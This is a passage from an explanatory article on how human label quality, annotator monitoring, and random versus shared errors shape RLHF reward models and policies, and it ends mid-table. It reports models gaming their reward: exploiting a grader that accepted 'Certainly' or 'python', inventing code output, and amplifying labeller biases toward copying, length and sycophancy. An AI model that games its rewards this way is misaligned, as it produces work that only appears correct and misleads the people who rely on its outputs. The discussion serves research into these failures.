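Ziegler and colleagues reported in 2019 that a labeller and one of the researchers chose the same Reddit summary out of four 38% of the time. Correcting for the 25% agreement expected by chance gives (0.38 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.17. The table applies the same correction to OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, where labellers chose between two summaries.

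| Pair | 2019, best of four | Corrected | 2020, better of two | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher and a labeller | 38% | 0.17 | 73–77% | 0.46–0.54 |
| Two labellers | 46% | 0.28 | 72–73% | 0.44–0.46 |
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |

Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, on comparisons between two summaries by the same imitation-trained model. The researchers had labelled more of these comparisons than of any other kind. Across all the training data, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that labellers agreed with researchers 73% of the time. The margins of error are 2 to 4 points.

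After the correction, the researchers agreed with each other about as often in 2020 as in 2019. The labellers' agreement with researchers rose from far below that level to about match it.

Even after this correction, agreement scores from the two tasks are not equivalent. For example, labellers might all be able to tell two good summaries from two bad ones, but be unable to separate the two good ones or the two bad ones. If two labellers each pick the best of the four, they agree half the time, which corrects to 0.33. If they instead judge random pairs of the same summaries, they agree 83% of the time, which corrects to 0.67, even though their judgement is no better.

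The 2020 team also excluded comparisons where either person had no preference, which removes some of the closest calls and raises the agreement rate. In 2019, labellers had to pick one of the four.

Comparing labellers with researchers within each project is safer, because both groups faced the same task. In 2019 the labellers' corrected agreement with researchers was about a third of the researchers' agreement with each other, but in 2020 it was at least as high as the researchers' agreement with each other. A change in the number of options could not easily produce a shift that large.

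### How OpenAI monitored its labellers in 2020

The 2020 team sent most comparisons to a single labeller, but drew 10–20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool so that more than one person would judge them. The researchers also occasionally did some of the comparisons themselves and measured how often each labeller agreed with their answers.

These figures are imprecise for any one person. The contractors averaged about 800 comparisons each, of which 80 to 160 probably came from the shared pool. With 80 shared comparisons, a labeller whose true agreement rate is 73% could easily score between 63% and 83%. With 160, the range is still 66% to 80%. The researchers called such statistics "crude measures of quality".

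Agreement depended heavily on the comparison as well as the labeller. It ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries by the same trained policy, and the easiest were between a summary from an imitation-trained model and the human-written reference. A labeller who received mostly hard comparisons would look worse than an equally good one who didn't, which is a reason to measure labellers on shared questions. Agreement may also fall during a project simply because the policy's outputs have become harder to tell apart.

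Labellers answered on a nine-point scale, from confident that summary A was better to confident that summary B was. Because people use such scales differently, the researchers calculated a separate confidence threshold for each labeller, above which they expected the labeller's choices to match their own 80% of the time on average. They used only these more confident choices to decide which version of a reward model to keep. This reduces noise in the test but also makes it easier, since people tend to be most confident when one summary is clearly better.

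The team also watched for labeller drift, a gradual change in the standards that labellers apply, which can happen as people grow used to the task or new labellers join. To detect it, the researchers included comparisons between the imitation-trained model's summaries and the human-written references in most batches. If labellers were to prefer the references 60% of the time in one month and 50% in another, with summaries from the same sources, their standards would probably have changed. In practice the rate stayed roughly constant.

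This check required little extra labelling because the comparisons, which made up about a third of the training set, also served as training data. But the team replaced its imitation-trained model several times, and the rates are directly comparable only while the same model is in use. The check would also not detect a change in taste that affects both kinds of summary equally. For example, if labellers came to dislike slang and both kinds contained similar amounts of it, the preference rate would not change.

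### Why a vote of three gained only five points

A team can also ask several people to judge the same comparison and take the majority choice. In a 2020 study, on comparisons that enough labellers had judged, a single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time and a majority of three did so 77% of the time.

A simple calculation predicts a larger gain. Suppose that the researchers are always right and that each labeller is right 72% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right when all three labellers are right or when exactly two are:

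0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 ≈ 0.81

The majority vote gained five points instead of the predicted nine. Labellers may have made some of the same mistakes, which voting cannot correct. But the researchers also made mistakes, which would lower the majority's score even when the majority was right.

The researchers' agreement with each other gives a rough idea of how often they were right. If each researcher is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

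a² + (1 − a)² = 0.73

This gives a value for a of about 0.84. A labeller who agrees with such a researcher 72% of the time would be right about 82% of the time, because some of their disagreements are the researcher's fault. A majority of three such labellers would be right about 92% of the time. Its expected agreement with the researcher, who is sometimes wrong, is much lower:

0.918 × 0.839 + 0.082 × 0.161 ≈ 0.78

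This prediction is close to the observed 77%. Under the same assumptions, two labellers should agree 71% of the time, and in the training data they agreed 72% of the time. If the researchers had been perfect and the labellers right 72% of the time, two labellers should have agreed on only 60% of comparisons.

The calculation is only illustrative, because the observed rates come from different subsets of the data and the formulas assume that every comparison is equally hard and has one right answer. It still shows why agreement with researchers has a ceiling. If researchers are right 84% of the time, a labeller who never made a mistake would agree with them only 84% of the time.

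The 2020 team usually bought one label per comparison because it wanted as many comparisons as possible. That was probably sensible for training. If the value of a label grows with the square of its margin over chance, a vote that is right 77% of the time is worth about one and a half labels that are right 72% of the time, but it requires three labels. Voting is easier to justify for test data, where a team reuses the same answers to judge many models.

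### Gold questions on subjective tasks

Gold questions are comparisons whose answers seem certain, so labellers can be checked without an unreliable reference. Ten gold questions can catch most people who guess. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, someone guessing between two answers passes about 5% of the time, while someone who is right on 95% of such questions passes 99% of the time.

Testing labellers adds labour to a project. Ziegler and colleagues point out that people spend time answering quality-control questions that never enter the training data, and that the vendor throws away the work of those who fail. On a short project, this can take more labour than producing the labels the researchers use. A vendor that keeps track of its good workers can spread this labour over several projects.

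On subjective tasks, the questions with certain answers are usually the easy ones, as Scale's gold questions were in 2019. If people agree on 40% of comparisons and find the other 60% close, all the gold questions will come from the 40%. A labeller who judges those correctly but clicks at random on the rest can get every gold question right, even though most of their labels are noise.

However, close comparisons make unfair gold questions. In 2020, labellers split four to three over the two summaries of the anxious bride's post, so at least three would have failed whichever answer the team had marked as correct. With enough questions like this, the test would reject careful labellers whose taste differed from the question-writer's.

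Gold questions work best as a minimum standard and are much less useful for ranking the labellers who pass. They also don't detect shortcuts that give the right answers.

### Asking the same person twice

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose checking labellers against their own earlier answers by giving each one a random sample of their comparisons a second time and counting how often the two answers match. They call this self-consistency monitoring. It requires neither an expert nor a right answer, and labellers with unusual tastes can pass because they only have to agree with themselves.

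The method assumes, as Cai and Li's does, that a labeller reads carefully on a share η of comparisons and picks at random on the rest. Even careful readers sometimes change their minds, and they do so with probability δ/2. The probability that a labeller gives the same answer twice is then:

P(same answer) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

When an expert checks the work instead, the probability that the labeller and expert agree is:

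P(agreement with expert) = 1/2 + c̄η/2

Here c̄ is the average of a quantity c, which describes how strongly careful labellers and the expert lean towards the same answer:

c = 4(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2)

For each comparison, p is the probability that a careful labeller prefers the first answer, and p_e is the probability that the expert does. If both probabilities are 95%, c is 0.81. If both are 60%, c is only 0.04, and comparing the labeller's choice with the expert's gives almost no information about whether the labeller was paying attention.

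Liu and colleagues show that repeated judgements are more informative than expert checks when careful labellers agree with their own earlier answers more often than they agree with the expert (1 − δ > c̄).

The table uses the formulas above to estimate how many comparisons a company would have to inspect to distinguish a labeller who always reads carefully from one who guesses on a fifth of comparisons. It assumes a 5% chance of misclassifying either labeller. The expert in the last row agrees with a careful labeller 73% of the time, the rate at which OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other in 2020.

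| Check | Match rate, always careful | Match rate, guesses on a fifth | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats, if careful labellers change 1% of their answers | 99% | 89% | About 60 |
| Repeats, if careful labellers change 10% of their answers | 90% | 82% | About 200 |
| Expert who agrees with careful labellers 73% of the time | 73% | 68% | About 1,050 |

The number needed rises quickly as careful labellers become less consistent, but in these examples it stays well below the number for the expert.

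Liu and colleagues also used four public preference datasets to estimate how much expert checking is needed. On three of them, an expert would need to inspect between 100 and 500 comparisons to bring the error rates down to a reasonable level. On the fourth, where most pairs had a clear winner, far fewer would be enough. These estimates are optimistic because they assume the checker knows the true probability that people prefer each answer. If each labeller produces 1,000 comparisons a week, a company that assesses everyone weekly would need experts to check several hundred per labeller, and might do just as well to pay the experts to label the data instead.

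The advantage of repeats depends on δ, for which Liu and colleagues assume a range of values. It also depends on careless answers being random. A labeller who always picks the longer answer will repeat every choice and appear careful, although an expert might notice the pattern. Someone who always clicks on the left will also pass, unless the company swaps the order of the answers when it repeats the comparison. A labeller who recognises a repeated comparison may repeat the earlier choice from memory. Self-consistency monitoring would probably not have caught the labellers in 2019 who looked only for copied text.

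Tying pay to consistency could make such shortcuts more attractive. In theory, paying in proportion to the share of matching answers works better than paying a single bonus for passing a threshold. Liu and colleagues prove that, with proportional pay, the company's loss from being unable to see labellers' effort shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of repeats. Going from 100 repeats to 400 would cut that loss by three quarters, compared with a little over half for a bonus. But the theory doesn't allow for labellers earning the money in the easiest way, by adopting a simple rule and following it every time.

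### What disagreement can mean

Labellers can agree for bad reasons, such as taking the same shortcut, and can also disagree for good reasons. InstructGPT's screened labellers agreed with one another less often than its unscreened labellers did, but OpenAI had chosen the screened group partly for their sensitivity to different people's preferences.

Labellers may also interpret the instructions differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of "helpful", which one labeller may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both labellers can be careful and consistent, so repeated questions would not reveal the problem. Researchers could find it by interviewing labellers about how they understand the criteria, or by testing whether particular questions divide groups of labellers in unexpected ways. They could then fix the instructions.

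Ghafouri and colleagues argue more broadly that some labels do not record a settled preference. They draw on survey research going back to Converse, who in 1964 found only a weak relationship between people's answers to the same political questions at different times. Many respondents seemed to have no stable opinion but answered anyway. Later research found that people often form a preference only when asked for it, using whatever the wording brings to mind. For example, they may choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% mortality rate.

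Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in preference data using PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbot replies. They found 683 cases in which the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

In 44 of these cases, the prompt, reply and model were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real preference to report, and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot. In one non-attitude, a person scored a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In one constructed preference, someone scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These classifications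 are uncertain, since a careless click on the greeting would look just like a non-attitude.

Wording affected ratings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a more technical request for much the same thing. That person may have had a firm view about sabotaging reactors but failed to recognise the sabotage in the second prompt. The analysis covered only seven pairs of prompts, three of which had equivalent meanings.

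The less consistent half of the PluriHarms labellers rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent labellers changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistent people really are more lenient, their answers skew the results in one direction instead of averaging out. The scale could account for part of the difference, though, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these labellers would improve a reward model.

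The researchers reject inattention as the explanation, because the inconsistencies persisted among labellers who passed attention checks. Demographic, political and psychological traits also explained little of the variation, so a team could not easily screen out inconsistent labellers in advance.

Comparisons are probably more stable than these scores. Someone who scores a reply 87 one day and 54 the next may still prefer it to the other reply on both days. Unstable scores were one reason OpenAI switched to comparisons in 2019. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that many labelling tasks involve clear differences in quality, about which people probably have stable preferences.

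The 2020 vote suggests that a lack of preference does not explain all the disagreement over summaries. If everyone had agreed on 44% of the comparisons, and both labellers and researchers had picked at random on the rest, any two people would have agreed 72% of the time, as the labellers did. A majority of three labellers would also have agreed with a researcher only 72% of the time, because a majority of random choices is still random. The actual majority agreed with a researcher 77% of the time, so people must have leaned towards the same answer on some of the disputed comparisons.

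### What the labellers are there to do

Whether a disagreement counts as an error depends on the labellers' role. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers use labellers in three ways, often without making clear which they intend. Labellers may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or, as representatives of the wider public, they may have the authority to decide how a model should behave.

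| Role | Example question | If a labeller and a researcher disagree | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | The researcher's choice stands | Gold questions answered by the researchers; agreement rates |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | Either may be wrong | Relevant expertise; agreement rates; gold questions with independently verified answers |
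| Evidence about a community's views | Are these song lyrics offensive? | Both may be giving honest, typical views | A representative sample; repeated questions |
| Authority | Should the model take a side in a political controversy? | The labellers' collective decision counts | A random, representative sample; repeated questions |

Coyne gives these examples and advises against using agreement rates or designers' gold answers when labellers represent a community or have authority. People in a varied population should be expected to disagree. Repeated questions suit these roles because they compare each labeller's answers only with that labeller's own earlier answers. An inconsistent answer would be grounds for investigation rather than automatic removal, since someone with no settled opinion is still part of the public.

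Coyne places OpenAI's summarisation projects and InstructGPT in the first row. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, so how often labellers agreed with them directly measured success. Anthropic's 2022 assistant fits better among the projects that used labellers as evidence, because Anthropic largely let its workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The workers' 63% agreement with the researchers is harder to interpret, since Anthropic had not asked them to reproduce the researchers' judgements.

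Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose of a project. If a company recruits a representative group and then dismisses anyone who disagrees with its staff, the group is no longer representative. The company could still claim that the public made the decisions, and Coyne warns that companies might use such claims to avoid responsibility for how their models behave. Coyne finds milder inconsistencies in existing projects, including Anthropic's. The chat channel where Anthropic's researchers discussed difficult cases made the workers' judgements less independent, although Coyne accepts that it may have been necessary.

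A developer could object that label quality is simpler than this discussion suggests. Once a team has defined a task, such as summarising a post, people can do it badly, and the team needs a standard for judging when they have. Coyne's scheme is compatible with this objection, since some questions have answers that do not depend on anyone's opinion. Coyne recommends breaking a judgement into separate parts and choosing the role that suits each.

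OpenAI's 2020 instructions asked labellers to score individual summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. A summary that stated anything, however small, that the post did not mention or that contradicted the post could score at most 5 for accuracy. A labeller who gave the flea summary 7 for accuracy, despite its false claim about Comfortis, would therefore be wrong, whatever their taste in summaries. This means accuracy scores can be used as fair gold questions even when the overall choice cannot.

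How heavily to penalise an invented detail compared with a missing one depends on priorities. If labellers are meant to apply the researchers' judgement, the researchers have to set the weighting with a rule or examples. If the team wants to learn what the labellers themselves value, it should record how their judgements split, because a majority vote would discard that information.

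## Why shared errors do more damage than random ones

Every large set of labels contains errors, however a team defines an error. Random errors average out over many labels, but shared errors do not. Simple calculations show how large the difference can be.

### What random errors do to a comparison

Suppose careful labellers prefer summary A to summary B with probability p, but labellers sometimes slip and record the opposite choice. Call the probability of a slip e. (In this section e is an error rate, not the constant in the preference formula.) A wins a comparison if the labeller prefers A and records it correctly, or prefers B and slips:

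observed share for A = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives A's lead over an even split:

observed share − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

If e is below one half, the summary that careful labellers prefer still wins most comparisons, but its lead shrinks. The sampling error in a share falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a lead 1 − 2e times as large takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. The table assumes p is 70%.

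| Error rate e | Comparisons A wins | Labels needed, relative to no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 1 |
| 10% | 66% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 62% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 58% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 54% | 25 times |

An error rate of 20% has the same effect as 40% of labellers tossing a coin, because a coin toss is right half the time.

Theoretical work on trained models gives the same factor. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They derived a limit on how far the trained policy's average reward can fall short of the best possible. The limit is proportional to 1/(1 − 2e) and to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, so keeping it constant as e rises requires n to grow as 1/(1 − 2e)². *SquareχPO* (2025) argues that this limit does not shrink to zero as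 labels accumulate. Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, prove one that does, with the same factor. They studied companies that flip labels deliberately to protect people's privacy, but the same mathematics applies to accidental errors.

More labels do not undo all the harm, though. A 70% preference for A corresponds to a gap of 0.85 between the two summaries' scores, and a 62% preference to a gap of 0.49. The gap will stay near 0.49 however many labels the team collects, because A wins only 62% of the recorded comparisons. The smaller gap counts for less against the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model is equally likely to write A and B, and β is 0.25, the ideal policy writes A 97% of the time when the labels contain no slips and 88% of the time when e is 20%.

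The team can compensate by lowering β to about 0.14. Rescaling the scores to a standard spread, as Ziegler and colleagues did, has a similar effect. Neither method corrects the scores perfectly, because slips compress large gaps more than small ones. For a summary that careful labellers prefer 99% of the time, slips reduce the gap from 4.6 to 1.3.

Chowdhury and colleagues correct the training loss instead:

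corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss for the recorded choice − e × loss for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2e)

This equals, when averaged over the slips, the loss that error-free labels would have given. The team needs to know e to use it, and in practice would have to find a suitable value by trial.

In experiments, reward models have tolerated a lot of random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), researchers randomised some or all of the training labels and tested the reward models on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons in which the better answer is known. The models scored 80.4% with a quarter of the labels randomised, 75.7% with half and 72.2% with three quarters. The score dropped to 53.2%, close to guessing, only when every label was random.

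### How a minority can reverse the ranking

Now suppose that A is the better summary and B is copied from the post. Careful labellers still prefer A 70% of the time, but a fraction f of labellers follow a rule of always picking the copied summary:

observed share for A = (1 − f)p

If f is 30%, A wins 49% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score the copied summary slightly higher, even though careful labellers favour A by more than two to one. If the same 30% of labellers had guessed, A would have won 64%.

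The ranking reverses once f exceeds 1 − 1/(2p), which is 29% of labellers when p is 70% but only 17% when p is 60%. Fewer labellers therefore need to follow a shortcut for it to decide close comparisons, which become more common as a policy improves.

With 100 comparisons of this kind, the copied summary would come out ahead about 58% of the time. That would rise to 74% with 1,000 comparisons and 98% with 10,000.

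Weng and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their model, a fraction α of the labels come from some other source, which can be as misleading as it likes. Leaving out constants, the limit on the trained policy's shortfall becomes:

shortfall ≤ 1/√n + α

More labels shrink 1/√n but do not change α. A matching result for a simpler estimation problem indicates that no training method can avoid an error floor of this size in the worst case. Bad labels in a real project may do less harm. For example, labels chosen by coin toss do not change how the outputs rank.

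The labellers who follow the rule do not have to know one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a similar mixture to show that a shift in one direction survives averaging even when everyone works independently. If labellers also influence one another or work under the same conditions, their errors become correlated, which does a separate kind of harm by reducing the number of independent opinions:

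effective number of labellers = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, 1,000 labellers each judge one comparison. If they work in groups of 200 that share conditions, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent labellers. The 0.1 is an assumption, since nobody has measured this correlation for preference labelling.

### How training enlarges the error

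Suppose that copying is in truth no better or worse than summarising in fresh words, and that the starting model copies 10% of the time. If the shortcut leads the reward model to give copied summaries a bonus b, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of copying by exp(b/β), where exp(x) is 2.718 raised to the power x:

odds of copying after training = (0.1/0.9) × exp(b/β)

With a bonus of 1, copying rises to 45% when β is 0.5 and to 86% when β is 0.25. That bonus requires 46% of labellers to follow the rule if the others split evenly, but smaller groups also have a large effect when β is low.

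| Labellers who always pick the copied summary | Bonus | Copying at β = 0.5 | Copying at β = 0.25 | Copying at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 14% | 20% | 45% |
| 30% | 0.6 | 28% | 57% | 98% |
| 46% | 1.0 | 45% | 86% | Over 99.9% |

These are figures for the ideal policy, which real training only approaches.

Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for how much any behaviour changes under the ideal policy. For copying, it is:

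change in the rate of copying = s(1 − s)(M₁ − M₀)/M

The copying rate changes by s(1 − s)(M₁ − M₀)/M, where s is the starting rate, M₁ is the average of exp(score/β) over the starting model's copied summaries, M₀ is the average over its other summaries, and M is the average over all of them. With a bonus of 1 for copying and β at 0.5, the change is 0.1 × 0.9 × (7.39 − 1)/1.64, or 35 percentage points, which takes copying from 10% to 45%.

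If the starting model never copies, s is zero and there is nothing to amplify. The formula also gives the most weight to the highest scores, so a few copied summaries with extremely high scores could make copying more common even if copied summaries scored lower on average.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier research in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for longer answers in the human data.

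Researchers can compare random and systematic errors more cleanly when a computer program replaces the labellers, because they can plant the errors themselves. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to do arithmetic while a program marked the answers. Moderate random errors delayed learning but made little difference to the final result. They then made the program accept any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and followed it with mostly correct working, but its accuracy stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation computer code and invented the output.

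*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports final accuracy of 85.6% with a perfect program, 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% with the "python" fault.

The overall error rate predicted the damage poorly in another test by Egashira and colleagues, in which the program accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Accuracy levelled off when the program accepted such answers evenly on both sides of the right one, but collapsed when it favoured one side, even though its error rate was then lower.

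These results apply only partly to labellers. The program's verdict rewards the model directly, whereas a labeller's choice first has to influence a reward model. The planted faults were also simpler than most human habits.

Random errors can do harm in such experiments too. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts from theory that a model will improve as long as the program accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If both kinds of error occur at rate e, the difference between the two acceptance rates is 1 − 2e, the same factor as for labels. But Gupta and Joshi found that random errors also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a penalty holds the model near its starting point. They also cite one language model that scored 72.0% on a mathematics test with 40% of its rewards reversed, against 75.9% with correct rewards, and another that collapsed with only 30% reversed.

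### Matching the remedy to the error

The table applies three remedies to the two kinds of error. In both columns, careful labellers prefer A 70% of the time. Before any remedy, A's share has fallen to 62% where labellers make random slips at a rate of 20%, and to 49% where 30% of labellers follow a shared rule.

| Remedy | Random slips: A's share | Shared rule: A's share |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many labels | Still 62%, with about a third of the sampling error | Still 49%, with about a third of the sampling error |
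| A majority vote of three | 67.7% | 48.5% |
| Training or a new pool that removes half the error | 66% | 59.5% |

Majority voting helps with random errors because three labellers seldom make mistakes on the same comparison. But when a shared rule has already biased their choices, voting slightly increases the bias.

Better instructions can remove a shared error that comes from a misunderstanding. If labellers pick copied text because they believe accuracy is all that matters, a sentence about coverage and a few worked examples may be enough. Labellers who pick copied text to save time already know what the researchers want, so the team has to check their work or change how it pays them.

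An audit can identify these labellers quickly if the team knows what to look for. Suppose researchers pick ten comparisons in which the copied summary is clearly worse. A labeller following the rule will choose it all ten times. A careful labeller who chooses it 30% of the time has only about a 1% chance of choosing it seven or more times. A shortcut that nobody suspects is much harder to find, because the researchers have to label comparisons themselves and study the cases where labellers consistently disagree with them.

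A different labour pool helps only if its members don't have the same habit. Freelancers from another vendor may well find the same shortcut if the instructions and pay per task are unchanged. To reduce sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues suggest having someone other than the person who asked a question judge the answers, because they suspect that askers favour answers that repeat their own misconceptions. They have not tested this.

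Statistical methods can reduce the weight of unreliable labellers. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) use several people's judgements of each comparison. Their algorithm estimates the most likely true answers, uses those to estimate how often each labeller is right, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Training then gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable labellers agree. The researchers report better results than with standard methods.

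This should work well against random error, but it could make a shared error worse. In the example above, two careful labellers agree with each other on 58% of comparisons, while two labellers who follow the rule always agree. An algorithm that infers reliability from agreement may therefore rate the rule-followers as more reliable.

A developer can also correct the reward model without changing the labels. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the score of any answer that agrees with a user's mistake by just enough to stop training from making such answers more common. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes adding training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature is marked as worse. Both remedies require the developer to identify the bias first. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting a single bias can push training towards another. For instance, a reward model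 that no longer favours long answers might still favour a confident tone.

### Why the same labellers cannot reveal the fault

As in 2019, a shared error counts in the model's favour when the workforce that supplied the training labels also judges the result. When 30% of labellers always pick copied text and β is 0.25, copying rises from 10% to 57%. If the same pool then compares the trained model's summaries with the starting model's, the trained model wins 57% of the time. Careful readers would split evenly, because copying is assumed not to affect quality.

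A majority vote would raise the apparent win rate to 60%. Using three labellers' votes in the 2019 evaluation therefore guarded against individual mistakes but not against a shared preference for copied text.

New judges are a better test if they don't have the same reasons to take the shortcut. The researchers can also judge a sample themselves, without knowing which model wrote which summary. The most informative test for a suspected bias uses pairs that differ in one feature and are otherwise equally good. If labellers pick the copied version in 65% of these pairs, the team has measured the bias directly.

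### Where these calculations are too simple

Real error rates vary with the difficulty of the comparison. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, raising the share of randomised labels from a quarter to three quarters lowered RewardBench accuracy from 93.0% to 87.2% on ordinary chat questions, but from 67.8% to 54.8% on difficult ones. Some of the paper's other scores rose and fell erratically, so the exact figures are uncertain.

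Random errors can act like a shared bias when they are more common in some kinds of comparison than in others. Suppose careful labellers value accuracy and fluency equally, and choose the better summary 80% of the time when two summaries differ in only one of these. Clumsy writing is easy to spot, so labellers mistakenly choose the opposite of what they would have chosen with care in only 5% of comparisons where fluency differs. Invented facts are hard to spot, so labellers make this mistake in 40% of comparisons where accuracy differs. They then choose the more fluent summary 77% of the time and the more accurate one 56% of the time.

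By the preference formula, the reward model gives fluency a bonus of 1.21 and accuracy a bonus of 0.24. If the bonuses add up, it will predict that people prefer a fluent summary with invented facts to a clumsy but accurate one 72% of the time. Careful labellers would be evenly divided. The policy will learn to write fluently at the expense of accuracy, even though no labeller in this example is biased towards fluency.

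*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) addresses uneven errors by training a second model to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. In theory, using these estimates when training on the flipped labels leads to the same policy as training on clean ones. But the proof that the estimates converge quickly assumes that the starting reward model already reflects people's true preferences, and a team with such a model would have little need for the method.

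Random errors also make shared errors more damaging. If careful labellers prefer a summary 70% of the time and nobody guesses, the summary loses its lead once about 29% of labellers follow the copying rule. If another 30% of labellers guess, it loses its lead at 20%, because fewer careful votes remain to oppose the rule. Reducing random error therefore also gives some protection against shared error.

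The calculations also assume that the reward model reproduces the labellers' preferences exactly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested preference models on features such as flattery and found that they disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of evaluations. The paper traces the models' biases partly to small imbalances in the training data, which the models had magnified. An obvious bias in a policy therefore doesn't prove that most labellers shared it.

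Shapira and colleagues make a similar allowance in their theory. If a reward model cannot fit people's preferences exactly, their proof that it will favour sycophantic answers holds only if the labellers' bias is large compared with the model's own error.

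## Experiments on label quality and the trained model

OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 summarisation projects differed in much more than their labelling, although people who argue that better labellers make better models often cite them. In the 2019 project, the labellers favoured copied text and the model learned to copy. In 2020, OpenAI trained and supervised its labellers itself, and people preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones. Later experiments have tried to change only the labels, but most of them measure the reward model and not the policy it trains.

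### OpenAI's summaries in 2019 and 2020

Stiennon and colleagues had labellers compare their models' summaries with the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts. Labellers preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on labellers' comparisons, 61% of the time. They preferred those from a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the human summaries, 43% of the time. For the largest model trained on comparisons, with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was about 70%, or about 65% after a correction for length.

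Although the models had learned to summarise only Reddit posts, they also wrote summaries of news articles that were almost as good as the reference highlights. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the same labellers rated an article's first three sentences above its highlights.

The 2020 model's 70% win rate against human summaries is better evidence of quality than the 2019 model's 96% on Reddit posts, because the 2019 labellers often disagreed with the researchers. In the 2020 evaluations, labellers agreed with the researchers 73% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The human summaries were probably also harder to beat in 2020, because the team had left out posts with very short ones.

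The table lists the main differences between the projects.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion |
| Starting point of the main model | GPT-2, with no training on summaries | A model that had learned to imitate human summaries |
| Labels for Reddit posts | 60,000 | About 65,000 |
| What each label recorded | The best of four summaries | The better of two, with a confidence rating |
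| Collection | During training, with a 30-minute deadline | In large batches between training runs |
| Instructions | A short description of good and bad summaries | Six qualities in order of importance, with feedback on practice comparisons |
| Labellers | Freelancers whom Scale AI managed | About 80 contractors whom the researchers trained |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 million episodes | 1 million episodes, with a revised algorithm |

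Some of these changes would have helped even if the labels had stayed the same. OpenAI trained one 2019 model to imitate human summaries before training it on the labels. That model copied few whole sentences from Reddit posts, so OpenAI could have ended most of the copying there without changing its labellers. But most of the model's summaries that the researchers checked still contained factual errors, so adding this step would not have been enough.

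Model size also affected the win rate. In 2020 the larger model's win rate was about nine percentage points higher than the smaller model's, and both were trained on feedback from the same labellers.

The number of labels barely changed, so it probably doesn't explain the improvement. The rise in agreement with the researchers is good evidence that the 2020 labels were closer to what the researchers wanted. But the comparison cannot show how much those labels improved the model, or whether hiring mattered more than training and feedback. To measure the effect of hiring, OpenAI would have had to give both groups of labellers the same summaries and instructions, train identical models on each group's choices, and have other people judge the results.

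### Why removing weaker labellers did not help

Stiennon and colleagues also tried discarding some of their labels. Leaving out labellers who agreed less often with the researchers did not make the reward model more accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them still improved the reward model. The team gives no figures for these results, which concern only the reward model's accuracy.

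Who does the labelling may still matter despite this result, because discarding a weak labeller's work leaves the team with fewer labels, whereas hiring a better labeller from the start does not. If errors are random, the value of a set of labels is roughly their number multiplied by the square of the amount by which their average accuracy exceeds chance.

Suppose 80 of every 100 labels come from people who are right 75% of the time, and the other 20 from people who are right 65% of the time. The team could keep all the labels, drop those from the less accurate group, or replace that group before the project starts.

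| Choice | Labels | Average margin over chance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
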